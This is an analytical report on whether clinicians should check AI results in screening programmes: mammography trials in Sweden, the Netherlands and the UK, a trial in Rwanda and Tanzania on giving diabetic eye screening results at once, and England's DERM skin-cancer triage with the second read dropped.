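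The same confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer of them (82 compared with 93). That was the observed difference, but the data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. With 18% more, a programme would have about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

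The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused symptoms.

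The types of cancer found offer some evidence on this question. AI-supported reading and double reading each found 3 low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless. AI-supported reading found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 for double reading. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the slowest-growing grade. If the extra cancers were early finds, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next screening round.

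All readings took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The make matters because the same software can score cancers very differently on different machines, as the Swiss data showed. Swedish radiologists recall few women, about 2% in this trial. A programme with less experienced readers might get more false alarms from single reading.

### Letting the model decide when it is confident

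A Dutch group led by Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center has studied a more radical approach, in which no radiologist reads some of the mammograms. Allegretto describes the study in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The model acts autonomously when its prediction is confident, recalling the woman if the prediction is positive and giving her a normal result if it is negative. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram.

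The researchers compared several measures of uncertainty. The best one started from the model's average probability of cancer for the most suspicious region of the mammogram and took the entropy of that probability. If the probability is p, the usual formula is

entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when p is 50%. It is about 0.20 when p is 5% or 95%, so a low value can mean a confident positive or a confident negative. The researchers chose a cutoff for entropy and treated predictions below it as confident. Entropy measures only how far p is from 50%. If a model gives a real cancer a probability of 2%, the prediction counts as confident even though it is wrong, and no radiologist sees the mammogram.

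The data came from 41,469 mammograms taken in the Dutch screening programme between 2003 and 2018. The group chose the cutoffs using half of the women and tested them on the other half. Radiologists would have read 61.9% of the mammograms, hence the 38% reduction in workload. The recall rate would have been 23.6 per 1,000 instead of 23.9, and the detection rate 6.6 per 1,000 either way. Allegretto gives these rates as percentages, but they must be per 1,000 because the whole dataset has only 332 screen-detected cancers.

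The model decided alone on about 381 of every 1,000 mammograms, those where its prediction was confident. Radiologists and the model together recalled fewer than 24 women per 1,000, so at least 357 of those 381 women would have received a normal result without any radiologist looking at their images.

The model's predictions were better when it was confident, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 when it was uncertain. Radiologists also made more mistakes on the mammograms where the model was uncertain. The strategy would have missed one cancer that screening had found, an early milk duct cancer with calcium deposits in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist had missed it too, but the second disagreed, and arbitration led to a recall and the woman's diagnosis.

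This was a simulation on old mammograms, and it changed no woman's care. When the model would have recalled a woman whom radiologists had sent home, there was no immediate further imaging to show whether it was right. The simulation also reuses decisions that radiologists made when they were reading every mammogram, and they might decide differently if they read only the difficult ones. The time saved could well be less than 38%, since uncertain mammograms probably take longer to read. In a Radiological Society of North America statement carried by Healthcare in Europe (2025), Verboom said "We're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist's reading. She called for further research, ideally a prospective trial, to measure how much reading time the strategy would save.

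MASAI gives a rough idea of how many cancers such readings find. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. At 50 mammograms an hour, that is about 100 hours of reading for each cancer. Without those readings, the AI group would have had 238 screen-detected cancers instead of 244, still more than the 203 in the control group.

### Correct flags that radiologists dismissed

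Correct flags that radiologists dismiss are much harder to count than false alarms, because a woman who is sent home has no biopsy. Researchers have to wait to see whether she develops cancer.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial with 54,991 women, consensus meetings treated flags from software differently from flags from radiologists, AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports. Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the software's result, and the software acted as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a software score above a set level sent the mammogram to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

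| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the software | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| Software and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| Software and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

For every 1,000 women flagged by the software alone, the meetings would recall 46 and find about 10 cancers, compared with 142 recalls and about 5 cancers for every 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist alone. Recalls from software flags were also more likely to find invasive cancer (13%, compared with 3.07% of recalls from one radiologist's flags), according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

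These figures have at least two possible explanations. The radiologists at the meetings may have dismissed many correct flags from the software because they demanded stronger evidence when no colleague had seen anything. Or the software's flags may have been easier to sort, with a few clear cancers and hundreds of clear false alarms. Telling these explanations apart would require following up the 954 dismissals per 1,000, and the investigators planned to count the missed cancers once enough time had passed.

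The table also shows that both radiologists often made the same mistake. When both flagged a mammogram and the software did not, the meeting recalled more than half of the women, but only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer.

Even so, the trial's main result favoured the software. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (confidence interval 0% to 9%), with the consensus meetings still in place.

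A British study of 50,000 women from two National Health Service (NHS) screening centres examined dismissed flags more directly, with follow-up long enough to include cancers found later. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases as they normally would. A summary from France's Institut national du cancer reports that replacing the second reader with software was non-inferior to two human readers for sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 5%. Arbitration improved specificity by stopping some of the software's false alarms, but arbitrators also dismissed its flags for some women who were later found to have cancer, either between screenings or at the next one.

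The summary gives no number for either kind of decision. Particle.news' *AI Tools Boost Breast Cancer Detection in NHS Studies, Cutting Reading Workloads* mentions 93 correct findings that readers overruled, but attributes them to a separate feasibility study in London. It gives no matching count of false alarms, so the figure is of little use for comparing the two.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in an artificial setting with far more cancers than usual. In 1,760 readings, the human second reader missed 45 cancers, and the software had correctly flagged 13 of them. Most were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. In one case, the software marked a real cancer in the right breast and a false one in the left, and the radiologist dismissed the real one.

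Germany has the largest body of routine data. In PRAIM, radiologists at 12 sites chose whether to use AI and did so for 260,739 of 463,094 women. *PRAIM Studie* gives detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports slightly fewer recalls with AI (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3 without) and a higher share of recalled women who had cancer (17.9%, compared with 14.9%). These figures combine every flag that radiologists accepted or dismissed, so a good overall result can still include wrongly dismissed cancers. The comparison also wasn't randomised, and radiologists may have used AI on different kinds of mammograms.

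### Whether a recall would have found the cancer

A correct flag helps a woman only if the tests after it find the cancer. In the Swiss programme "donna", 26.1% of the women who later had interval cancers had been discussed at a consensus meeting at their previous screening because radiologists had noticed something, compared with about 10% of all women. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that about half of these women with interval cancers, or 13.5% of all interval cancers, were then recalled for further investigation that found no cancer, while the meetings dismissed the remaining cases.

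Software sometimes flags cancers years before diagnosis. In Norwegian data, nearly 40% of women with cancer had received the highest risk score at their previous screening, according to AuntMinnie's *AI gives high risk scores to nearly 40% of breast cancers*. But *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* suggests that many of these early flags would be hard to act on. Two models had each marked the correct place on 35 mammograms taken two years before diagnosis. In hindsight, radiologists judged 89% of the first model's mammograms and 83% of the second's to be normal or to show only minimal, non-specific signs. They classified every mammogram marked in the wrong place as normal, so some of the high scores were right only by coincidence.

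### Sending the highest scores straight to recall

The best argument for skipping the radiologist is that the highest AI scores indicate cancer as reliably as ordinary recalls do. Among MASAI's first 80,000 women, at least 28% of those with scores in the top 1% had cancer, compared with 25% of those recalled after ordinary double reading. If 25% is high enough to justify a recall, a score in the top 1% would seem to justify one too, even if no radiologist has read the scan.

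But that 28% is an average over women whom a radiologist can quickly tell apart. Directly recalling all 655 of these women in the full trial would have added about 400 recalls, raising the AI group's total from 1,110 to roughly 1,510. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, reading the 490 highest-scoring mammograms twice prevented 301 recalls and would have taken only about 20 hours at the trial's assumed reading speed.

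Skipping the reading would not save much time either. In an NHS study, the software finished its reading in 17.7 minutes on average, while the first human reader took 2.08 days, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. Two days of delay would raise the hazard of death by less than 1%, based on the proportional estimate from Ungvari and colleagues. Most of those two days is time spent in a queue. MASAI's worklist labelled the exams with the highest scores so that radiologists could read them first, and the American clinics went further by offering same-day imaging.

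The stronger reason to consider direct recall is that readers may wrongly dismiss cancers. Suppose the harms are those in the earlier invented example where only another scan follows the flag: 0.1 units for a needless scan, 0.05 for the delay and 2 for a dismissed cancer. Suppose also that 72% of the 255 recalled women in the full trial had cancer, as in the first report. By the break-even formula, direct recall would then do less harm than reading first if more than about 15 of the 400 dismissed women had a cancer that further imaging would have found.

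Fifteen is possible. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10. If that held in MASAI, about 37 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group were in women who scored 10, and some of those women would have been in the top 1%. Cancers found at the next screening would add to the number, but cancers that further imaging would have missed don't count. Longer follow-up can also change the balance, since a study covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2025) suggests that some of the software's apparent false alarms turn out to be cancers years later.

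On present evidence, a radiologist should still read the highest-scoring mammograms before a recall, preferably on the day they are taken. To guard against wrongful dismissals, a programme could require a second opinion before anyone dismisses one of these flags, or invite the dismissed women back before the usual two years. The MASAI researchers could find out whether that is worthwhile by counting how many of the 82 interval cancers came from the 400 women whom the radiologists sent home.

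## Diabetic eye screening in Rwanda: a result at once or after human grading

Diabetic eye disease usually takes months or years to get worse, so waiting a few days for a second check makes almost no difference to the eye. But patients who go home without a result may never come back. A randomised trial in Rwanda measured how many more patients see an eye doctor if they are told at once that the software has flagged their photographs, rather than after a person has graded them.

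### How the screening works

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that high blood sugar causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Patients often notice nothing until the disease is advanced, when treatment is much less effective. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024), early detection and timely treatment can prevent blindness in 95% of people whose retinopathy threatens their sight. The treatments are laser and drugs that limit blood vessel growth.

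Early diabetic retinopathy has no symptoms, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of everyone with diabetes, typically once a year. England's programme began in 2003 and was screening 2.2 million people a year by 2017–18, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Retinopathy is no longer the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults in the UK.

In the Kilimanjaro region of Tanzania, a mobile team visits diabetes clinics with a retinal camera. For years the team took the photographs on a laptop back to the referral hospital, where a trainee eye doctor graded them, usually a few weeks later. Staff then phoned or texted the patients who needed to come in. A consultant graded 10% of the photographs as quality control, according to *Reasons for poor follow-up of diabetic retinopathy patients after screening in Tanzania*.

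A model can grade the same photographs while the patient is still in the clinic. The American product IDx-DR gives one of three results within a minute: disease present, disease absent, or photographs too poor to judge. "Present" means referable disease, which is retinopathy bad enough that the patient should see an eye doctor.

### The RAIDERS trial

The Rwandan trial, called RAIDERS, ran at four clinics from March to July 2021. A program called Cybersight AI graded photographs from 823 adults with diabetes and flagged 275 of them (33.4%). The researchers randomised only these 275. They told 136 patients about the flag at once. The other 139 got their results three to five days later, after a person had graded their photographs.

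Every patient in the comparison had therefore already received the same kind of screening and result. Most trials of AI eye screening compare people who had a photograph with people who did not, or compare two ways of choosing whom to refer. RAIDERS did neither, so it comes closer than the others to measuring what patients lose by waiting for human grading.

Of the patients who heard at once, 70 (51.5%) went to their eye appointment within 30 days of hearing, compared with 55 (39.6%) of those who waited. The 30 days began when each patient got the news, so the waiting group had just as long to attend. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, give an odds ratio of 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 2.61. The difference is 11.9 percentage points, with an interval from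 about 0.2 to 23.6, so the true gain could be anywhere from close to nothing to nearly one extra visit for every four flagged patients.

Most of the missed visits would have been missed even without the wait. Out of 100 flagged patients, about 40 would have attended after waiting for human grading. Getting the result at once would have led about 12 more to attend, and the other 48 would still have stayed away.

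Leigh and colleagues' review gives no figure for how many flags the graders judged wrong, which is a serious gap in the evidence. If the graders cleared some patients and told them not to come, but the trial still counted them among the 139, some of the "missed" visits would be healthy people correctly staying at home. If the graders had cleared 32 of the 139, for example, the 55 who attended would be 51% of the remaining 107, and the wait would have had no effect on attendance. However, the trial defined attendance from the day patients learned that they needed a referral, and it had outcomes for all 275, which suggests that everyone in the waiting group was told they needed one. If so, RAIDERS measured how the wait affected attendance but not the benefit of the check.

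### Why patients do not come back

Once a patient has left the clinic, staff have to find them to deliver the result. Cleland and colleagues explain that Tanzania has no widely available postal service and that many older and poorer people have little or no access to a phone, which makes it practically impossible to deliver a late result to some patients. Others get the message but feel no symptoms and see no reason to travel. Only 42% of the people referred by the Kilimanjaro programme attended. In 300 interviews with the programme's patients, those interviewed were more likely to attend if they understood that retinopathy is treatable and knew where the hospital was.

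The groups in RAIDERS also differed in how they received their results. Patients who heard at once were given a report in the clinic, colour-coded by severity, while the others got text messages and phone calls. A report handed over in person may persuade more people to attend than a phone call, even one made the same day. Leigh and colleagues conclude that a prompt result by itself modestly improves attendance, but the trial cannot separate the effect of promptness from the effect of how patients were told.

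That distinction matters to a programme that could have a person grade the photographs during the visit. Leigh and colleagues point out that graders can do this on site or over a live link. In San Francisco, radiologists did something similar with flagged mammograms in 13 minutes. A grader for the Rwandan clinics would have had to check photographs from only the third of patients who were flagged, and those patients could have had the check and a conversation before leaving. The obstacle is having a grader available whenever a clinic is open.

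### A larger trial in Tanzania

Cleland and colleagues designed their trial to test removing the human check more completely. In the AI group, a program called SELENA+ graded the photographs and decided whom to refer, and staff told patients the result and counselled them on the spot. This is autonomous use, and it included people the software cleared, who went home without anyone having read their photographs. In the standard group, a trainee eye doctor graded the photographs, and patients got their results by phone two to four weeks later. Staff were to use the same counselling script in both groups.

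The trial included 2,378 people. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's announcement *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that 35.9% of those with referable disease in the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the standard group. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days to do so in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*.

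The 26-day gap is about as long as the usual wait for grading, so those who went seem to have gone about equally soon after hearing their result in both groups.

The difference of nearly 18 percentage points is larger than in Rwanda, but it reflects more than the wait. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2023), defines the main outcome as the share of people with true referable disease, as judged by British graders, who attended. A patient whose disease the trainee overlooked got no referral and counted as not attending. If the software overlooked fewer cases than the trainees, that alone would raise attendance in the AI group. The eight weeks also ran from the day of screening, so a patient who heard after four weeks had only four left to attend, while everyone in the AI group had the full eight.

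These differences make the trial a poor measure of the effect of delay. It is still a good test of the choice facing a Tanzanian health service, because adopting the AI pathway would change the grader, the timing and the conversation together. The trial was too small to show whether the AI pathway saves anyone's sight.

The researchers also planned to count the people without referable disease who attended the eye clinic in each group. The International Centre for Eye Health's summary of the results omits that count, but the centre has tested SELENA+ on photographs of 689 people from the Kilimanjaro programme, as described in *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026). Sensitivity was 91.8% and specificity 72.9%, so the software flagged about 27 of every 100 people who did not need a referral. It missed about 31 of the 379 who did, including one of the 93 with proliferative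 retinopathy, an advanced form in which new blood vessels grow. An earlier study in Zambia found a higher specificity of 89.0%.

### Two American studies of easier access

The ACCESS trial is often cited alongside RAIDERS, but it tested whether offering an AI eye examination at a diabetes appointment gets more people examined than a referral does. It enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre in Baltimore. Half had an IDx-DR examination during their diabetes appointment. The other half got a referral to an eye-care provider and a scripted explanation of why they should go. All 81 people in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the others within six months.

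Nobody photographed the control group's eyes at the clinic, so the trial did not compare the software with human grading. It shows that young people are much more likely to have an examination if it takes place where they already are. A technician with a camera and a human grader in the next room might have raised the examination rate just as much.

ACCESS also reported that 16 of the 25 young people whom the software flagged (64%) saw an eye-care provider, and compared this with the same 22%. But the 25 knew that a test had found something, while the control group knew only that they were due for a check, so the comparison is better evidence for the effect of a positive result than for the effect of a fast one.

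A retina specialist later reviewed every photograph in the AI group as a precaution, without delaying anyone. In the trial, the AI had an estimated sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. At those rates, about 15 of the 25 flags would have been false alarms.

In *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied 3,745 adults with diabetes whom primary care clinics had referred to the Johns Hopkins eye institute. They compared patients referred by their doctor with patients who had a positive or unreadable AI result. AI screening was associated with higher attendance, particularly among African American patients, as The Ophthalmologist reports. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) describes these patients as more likely to receive a referral, but everyone in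 the study already had one, and the difference was in attendance.

This study doesn't test removing a human check either, because the doctors in the comparison group were referring patients, not grading photographs. It also wasn't randomised. The researchers weighted the data to make the two groups similar in recorded medical and social circumstances, but a patient with a positive test has a stronger reason to attend than one whose doctor recommends a routine examination, and weighting can't remove that difference.

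Leigh and colleagues found the same pattern across six studies. Attendance rose by 37 to 42 percentage points where AI screening replaced referring everyone with diabetes, but by 12 to 24 points where it replaced human grading. Some of the studies with smaller gains also included extra help, such as text reminders. RAIDERS is therefore the best guide to what a programme would gain by removing the wait for results and changing little else.

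### Extra visits and needless visits

In Rwanda, there were 12 extra visits per 100 flagged patients when staff told them the result at once instead of after human grading. The number of needless referrals depends on how many flags are false. For Cybersight AI, the software used in Rwanda, that has to be estimated from the accuracy of a different program, SELENA+, in Zambia and Tanzania. If the software flags a third of all patients, as it did in Rwanda, about 76% of flags would be correct at the accuracy measured in Zambia, but only 27% at the accuracy measured in Tanzania.

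The table assumes that human graders stop every false alarm and dismiss no real disease. It also assumes that ill and healthy patients are equally likely to attend when told to. Real graders would do worse, and Cleland and colleagues describe limited training and quality control for graders in existing African programmes.

| Per 100 flagged patients | Zambian accuracy | Tanzanian accuracy |
|---|---|---|
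| Patients who need the referral | 76 | 27 |
| Of these, attend if told at once | 39 | 14 |
| Of these, attend if told after grading | 30 | 11 |
| Extra ill patients seen by telling at once | 9 | 3 |
| Extra needless referrals | 24 | 73 |
| Extra needless visits | 12 | 38 |

Telling patients at once leads to between one and two needless visits for each extra ill patient seen with the Zambian accuracy, and about 12 with the Tanzanian. By the break-even formula's reasoning, telling patients at once is still better with the Tanzanian accuracy if missing the visit is more than 12 times as bad for an ill patient as a needless visit is for a healthy one.

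That is plausible, because a needless visit usually does little harm. The patient loses part of a day, worries for a while, and may have eye drops that sting briefly and blur vision for a few hours. An eye doctor at the hospital examines the patient before any laser treatment, so the AI's finding still gets a second check. But a patient who has the disease and misses the visit may not learn how bad it is until their sight starts to go. Many will have another chance at the next annual screening, so a missed visit does not always lead to lost vision.

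An ophthalmologist visit that isn't needed for retinopathy can still reveal another eye disease. *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa* reports outcomes for 25 of the 79 people referred to an ophthalmologist. Seven had retinopathy, seven had cataracts and 11 had glaucoma. But an optometrist chose whom to refer, and a model trained only on retinopathy might not refer the same people.

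### Distant and crowded eye clinics

A needless visit is a much greater burden when the hospital is a day's journey away and the patient loses wages or has to bring a relative. It may also make that patient less willing to go after a later flag, which could be right. It is uncertain how much distance deters people. Woodward, Mwanansao and colleagues (2025) note in *Associations Between Laser Treatment Utilization, Regional Access, and Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy* that little is known about how distance affects whether patients in poorer regions take up laser treatment. In RAIDERS, rural patients had higher odds of attending than urban ones.

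In a crowded clinic, false alarms also delay people who are ill. *Performance and Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Portugal* cites a median wait of 3.2 months for an eye appointment at one hospital after a family doctor's referral. Suppose a clinic has 20 appointments for every 100 flagged patients and fills them in order of arrival. With the Tanzanian accuracy, telling everyone at once would bring in about 52 people, and only about five of the 20 who got appointments would be ill. After human grading, only the 11 ill patients would come, and the clinic could see them all. Even with the Zambian accuracy, about 15 of the 20 appointments would go to ill patients, compared with all 20 after grading. Telling patients at once therefore loses its advantage when appointments run out.

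Referring patients with unreadable photographs would make the crowding worse. RAIDERS excluded such photographs, but many programmes refer these patients as a precaution. In the three studies in Leigh and colleagues' review that did so, 29% to 58% of images were unreadable.

A crowded clinic could add a second automated test before referral. HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) describes a trial with 276 patients whose photographs suggested swelling at the centre of the retina. In one group, software also analysed a cross-sectional scan of the retina. False positives made up 24.1% of referrals in that group, compared with 69.1% when staff referred everyone on the photograph alone, and the scan missed no cases. The clinic needs a suitable scanner, but patients do not have to wait for a grader.

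Another solution is a parallel check, which none of these four studies tested. Staff would tell flagged patients at once and book an appointment, a person would grade the photographs over the next few days, and staff would call the patients who did not need the appointment. In the Tanzanian AI group, those who attended went after 10.9 days on average, so if grading were as quick as in Rwanda, staff could cancel many needless visits in time. Some calls would still fail, but a failed call would only send a healthy patient on an unnecessary trip, instead of leaving an ill patient without the result, as it did under the old routine.

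## Skin cancer referrals in England: phasing out the dermatologist's second read

Dermatology departments in England use a program called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) to sort photographs of suspicious moles and other skin lesions. A dermatologist still reviews every patient DERM flags, but hospitals are gradually ending the review of patients it clears. In the breast and eye programmes, the argument was mostly about whether a clinician should confirm a flag before anyone acts on it.

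### The urgent pathway and how DERM works

A GP who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent pathway, where the hospital should diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. Only 6% of these referrals turn out to be cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, which advises the National Health Service on new treatments and tests. Dermatologists are scarce, and the other 94% of referrals take up much of their time. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that more than 650,000 people joined the pathway in 2023/24 and 120,000 did not get an answer within 28 days.

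In a hospital that uses DERM, a nurse, healthcare assistant or photographer takes a picture of the lesion using a smartphone with a magnifying lens attached. DERM gives the lesion one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, three less serious conditions that still need a dermatologist's attention, or benign. If a lesion fits several labels, DERM picks the most serious one, even when a harmless one is more likely. A patient whose lesions are all labelled benign leaves the urgent pathway, with advice to come back if anything changes. For everyone else, an NHS dermatologist looks at the pictures remotely and decides whether the patient needs a biopsy, an appointment or nothing further. About a quarter of lesions are unsuitable for DERM, for example because they are under a nail or covered by hair, so a dermatologist assesses them without it.

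When hospitals began using DERM, they added a second read for the patients it cleared. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics, the company that makes DERM, looked at their pictures within 48 hours and either agreed to the discharge or sent the patient on to a hospital dermatologist (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*).

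In May 2025 NICE recommended DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence, and let hospitals use it without the second read for most patients. NICE updated the guidance, now numbered HTG746, in March 2026.

### Why a wrong discharge is harder to discover

If DERM flags a harmless lesion, a dermatologist looks at the pictures and a biopsy settles the doubtful cases, so the mistake is soon found. But if DERM clears a cancer, the patient goes home and nobody examines the lesion. In effect, the second check is left to the patient, who has no training and has been reassured by the result. The mistake is found only if the patient notices a change, sees the GP again and gets another referral.

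A clinician who reviews cases flagged by AI sometimes dismisses a real cancer, as in the breast programmes. A dermatologist who reviews DERM's benign results can only add referrals, so this check cannot dismiss a cancer that DERM has found. Its downside is the number of healthy people it sends to hospital.

Hospitals drop the second read on benign results because that saves the most time. Similarly, under the Dutch proposal for confidence-based mammogram reading, nearly all the decisions the model made alone would have been normal results.

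One NHS service that has moved to autonomous use reports 10,737 cases, with a sensitivity of 97.3% for skin cancer and a specificity of 74.0% for benign lesions. The service produced these figures itself and had worked with the company for two years beforehand. The specificity is fairly easy to believe because dermatologists see the false alarms, but the sensitivity is less certain because it includes only known cancers. Suppose a clinic knows of 100 cancers and DERM flagged 97 of them. If DERM also cleared five patients with cancer who have not come back, the true sensitivity is 97 out of 105, or 92%.

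Thomas and colleagues did look for such patients. They counted a cancer as missed if the patient came back within six months of discharge and a biopsy confirmed it. A panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert then investigated the cause. Six months is short for basal cell carcinoma, which usually grows slowly. A patient who moved away or went to another hospital could also be left out of the count.

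### The York assessment

NICE commissioned an independent assessment from a team at the University of York. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, reanalysed data the company had supplied from Birmingham and from Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London. DERM's sensitivity for any skin cancer was 96.1% and its specificity 65.4%. Without a second read, about 523 of every 1,000 lesions would lead to a discharge, and eight of those, or about one in 65, would be cancers.

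The harm depends on the type of cancer. Most of the eight would be basal cell carcinomas, which can destroy surrounding tissue if left for years but rarely kill. About two would be melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas. Delay can be fatal for people with melanoma. Nearly everyone diagnosed at stage 1 survives at least five years, compared with 30% at stage 4.

The York team found large gaps in the evidence. None of the studies tested patients further once a dermatologist had discharged them, so the accuracy of the whole pathway, with or without DERM, is largely unknown. Studies that reported exclusions left out 15.6% to 27.4% of participants, often because their lesions were hard to photograph, which probably makes the software look better than it is. The versions tested were older than the one now in use. Nobody had published data on how DERM affects waiting times, the cancer's stage at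 diagnosis, or deaths.

Only two studies had compared DERM with dermatologists on the same patients. In one, DERM's sensitivity was 94.0%, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists reading pictures remotely. In the other, DERM's sensitivity was 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists seeing patients in person, but its specificity was 45.0%, compared with their 77.4%. The confidence intervals for sensitivity overlapped in both studies. NICE's committee concluded that there was no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, but noted that neither study had tested whether the two were equivalent.

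### What the second read caught

Three sources report what happened to patients whom DERM cleared and a dermatologist then reviewed. The first is Thomas and colleagues' figures. The second is *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, which NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research group, carried out for the health department at four NHS sites. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three months of DERM at a hospital trust in Greater Manchester.

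| Where | Results reviewed | Sent on to the hospital | Cancers found | Reviews per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham and West Suffolk, older version | 1,561 | 583 (37%) | 12 | 130 |
| Birmingham and West Suffolk, newer version | 1,783 | 734 (41%) | 0 | none found |
| Four NHS sites | about 2,100 | 754 (36%) | 7 | 300 |
| Greater Manchester | 311 | 80 (26%) | 4 | 78 |

The second readers disagreed with DERM very often and were seldom right to do so. Hospital dermatologists discharged 41% of the patients they sent on at the four sites, and 36% in Birmingham and West Suffolk. Some caution is reasonable, because the second reader has only a picture and a short history, and a missed melanoma is far worse than a needless appointment. But sending on more than a third of the patients DERM cleared defeats much of the software's purpose.

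Most of the rescued cancers at the four sites were basal cell carcinomas, as were three of the four in Manchester. The other Manchester cancer was a squamous cell carcinoma. Earnshaw and colleagues also found three cancers, one of them an invasive melanoma, among lesions that DERM had labelled actinic keratosis, a scaly patch of sun damage. Those patients reached a clinic only because this trust sends patients with that label to a dermatologist. At a trust that gave them low priority, the patient with melanoma might have waited months.

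The zero in the second row is the strongest evidence for dropping the check. Thomas and colleagues, some of whom work for Skin Analytics, concluded that hospitals could safely do without it. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary with the same title, questioned how well the study could measure sensitivity. In a published *Response*, Thomas's group accepted part of the criticism about attrition bias, which arises when patients drop out of the data before anyone knows their outcome, but maintained that the bias did not substantially undermine the results. The newer version flagged or referred all 248 known cancers. But the second reader and DERM agreed on 1,049 benign results, and nobody examined those patients further, so any cancer they both missed would appear in the table as a correct discharge.

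York's estimate of one cancer in 65 discharges is also higher than any rate at which second readers found cancers. The readers may have missed some too, or the difference may come from how York counted, since some of the cleared lesions probably belonged to patients who went to hospital anyway for another lesion.

### What the check costs

The second read delays a cleared patient's result by up to two days, which is trivial for a disease that progresses slowly. The bigger problem is that it takes dermatologists' time away from other patients.

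The company charges £17 for a second read, and a remote review by NHS staff costs £8.20. At the rates from the four-site evaluation, that comes to about £6,000 for each cancer found, not counting any appointments or biopsies for patients who turn out to be healthy. The same calculation for Manchester gives about £1,500.

Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments by dropping the second read. At £17 each, £60,000 pays for about 3,500 reads. Those reads would find about 12 cancers at the four-site rate, 45 at the Manchester rate, and perhaps none at the rate for the newer version in Birmingham and West Suffolk. Such a trust would therefore be choosing between saving 900 appointments and finding roughly a dozen cancers, mostly of the least dangerous kind.

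Whether the 900 appointments are worth more depends on who gets them. The company told NICE that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are in patients on routine waiting lists, who may wait up to a year. If finding a cancer months earlier on the routine list counts the same as catching one through the second read, the trust benefits overall once one in 75 of the freed appointments leads to such an earlier diagnosis. That seems achievable, but only if the hospital gives the appointments to people on that list.

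NICE's clinical experts doubted that it would work so well. DERM recognises only a few types of benign lesion, and a patient who leaves the urgent pathway with an undiagnosed rash or a painful growth still needs a diagnosis. A dermatologist would typically have diagnosed such patients at the first appointment. Instead, many may join the routine list and make it longer.

### The objections to NICE's draft

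NICE's draft guidance had recommended DERM only for research. NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document* records the comments on that draft, many from the company and NHS England, which both wanted wider use.

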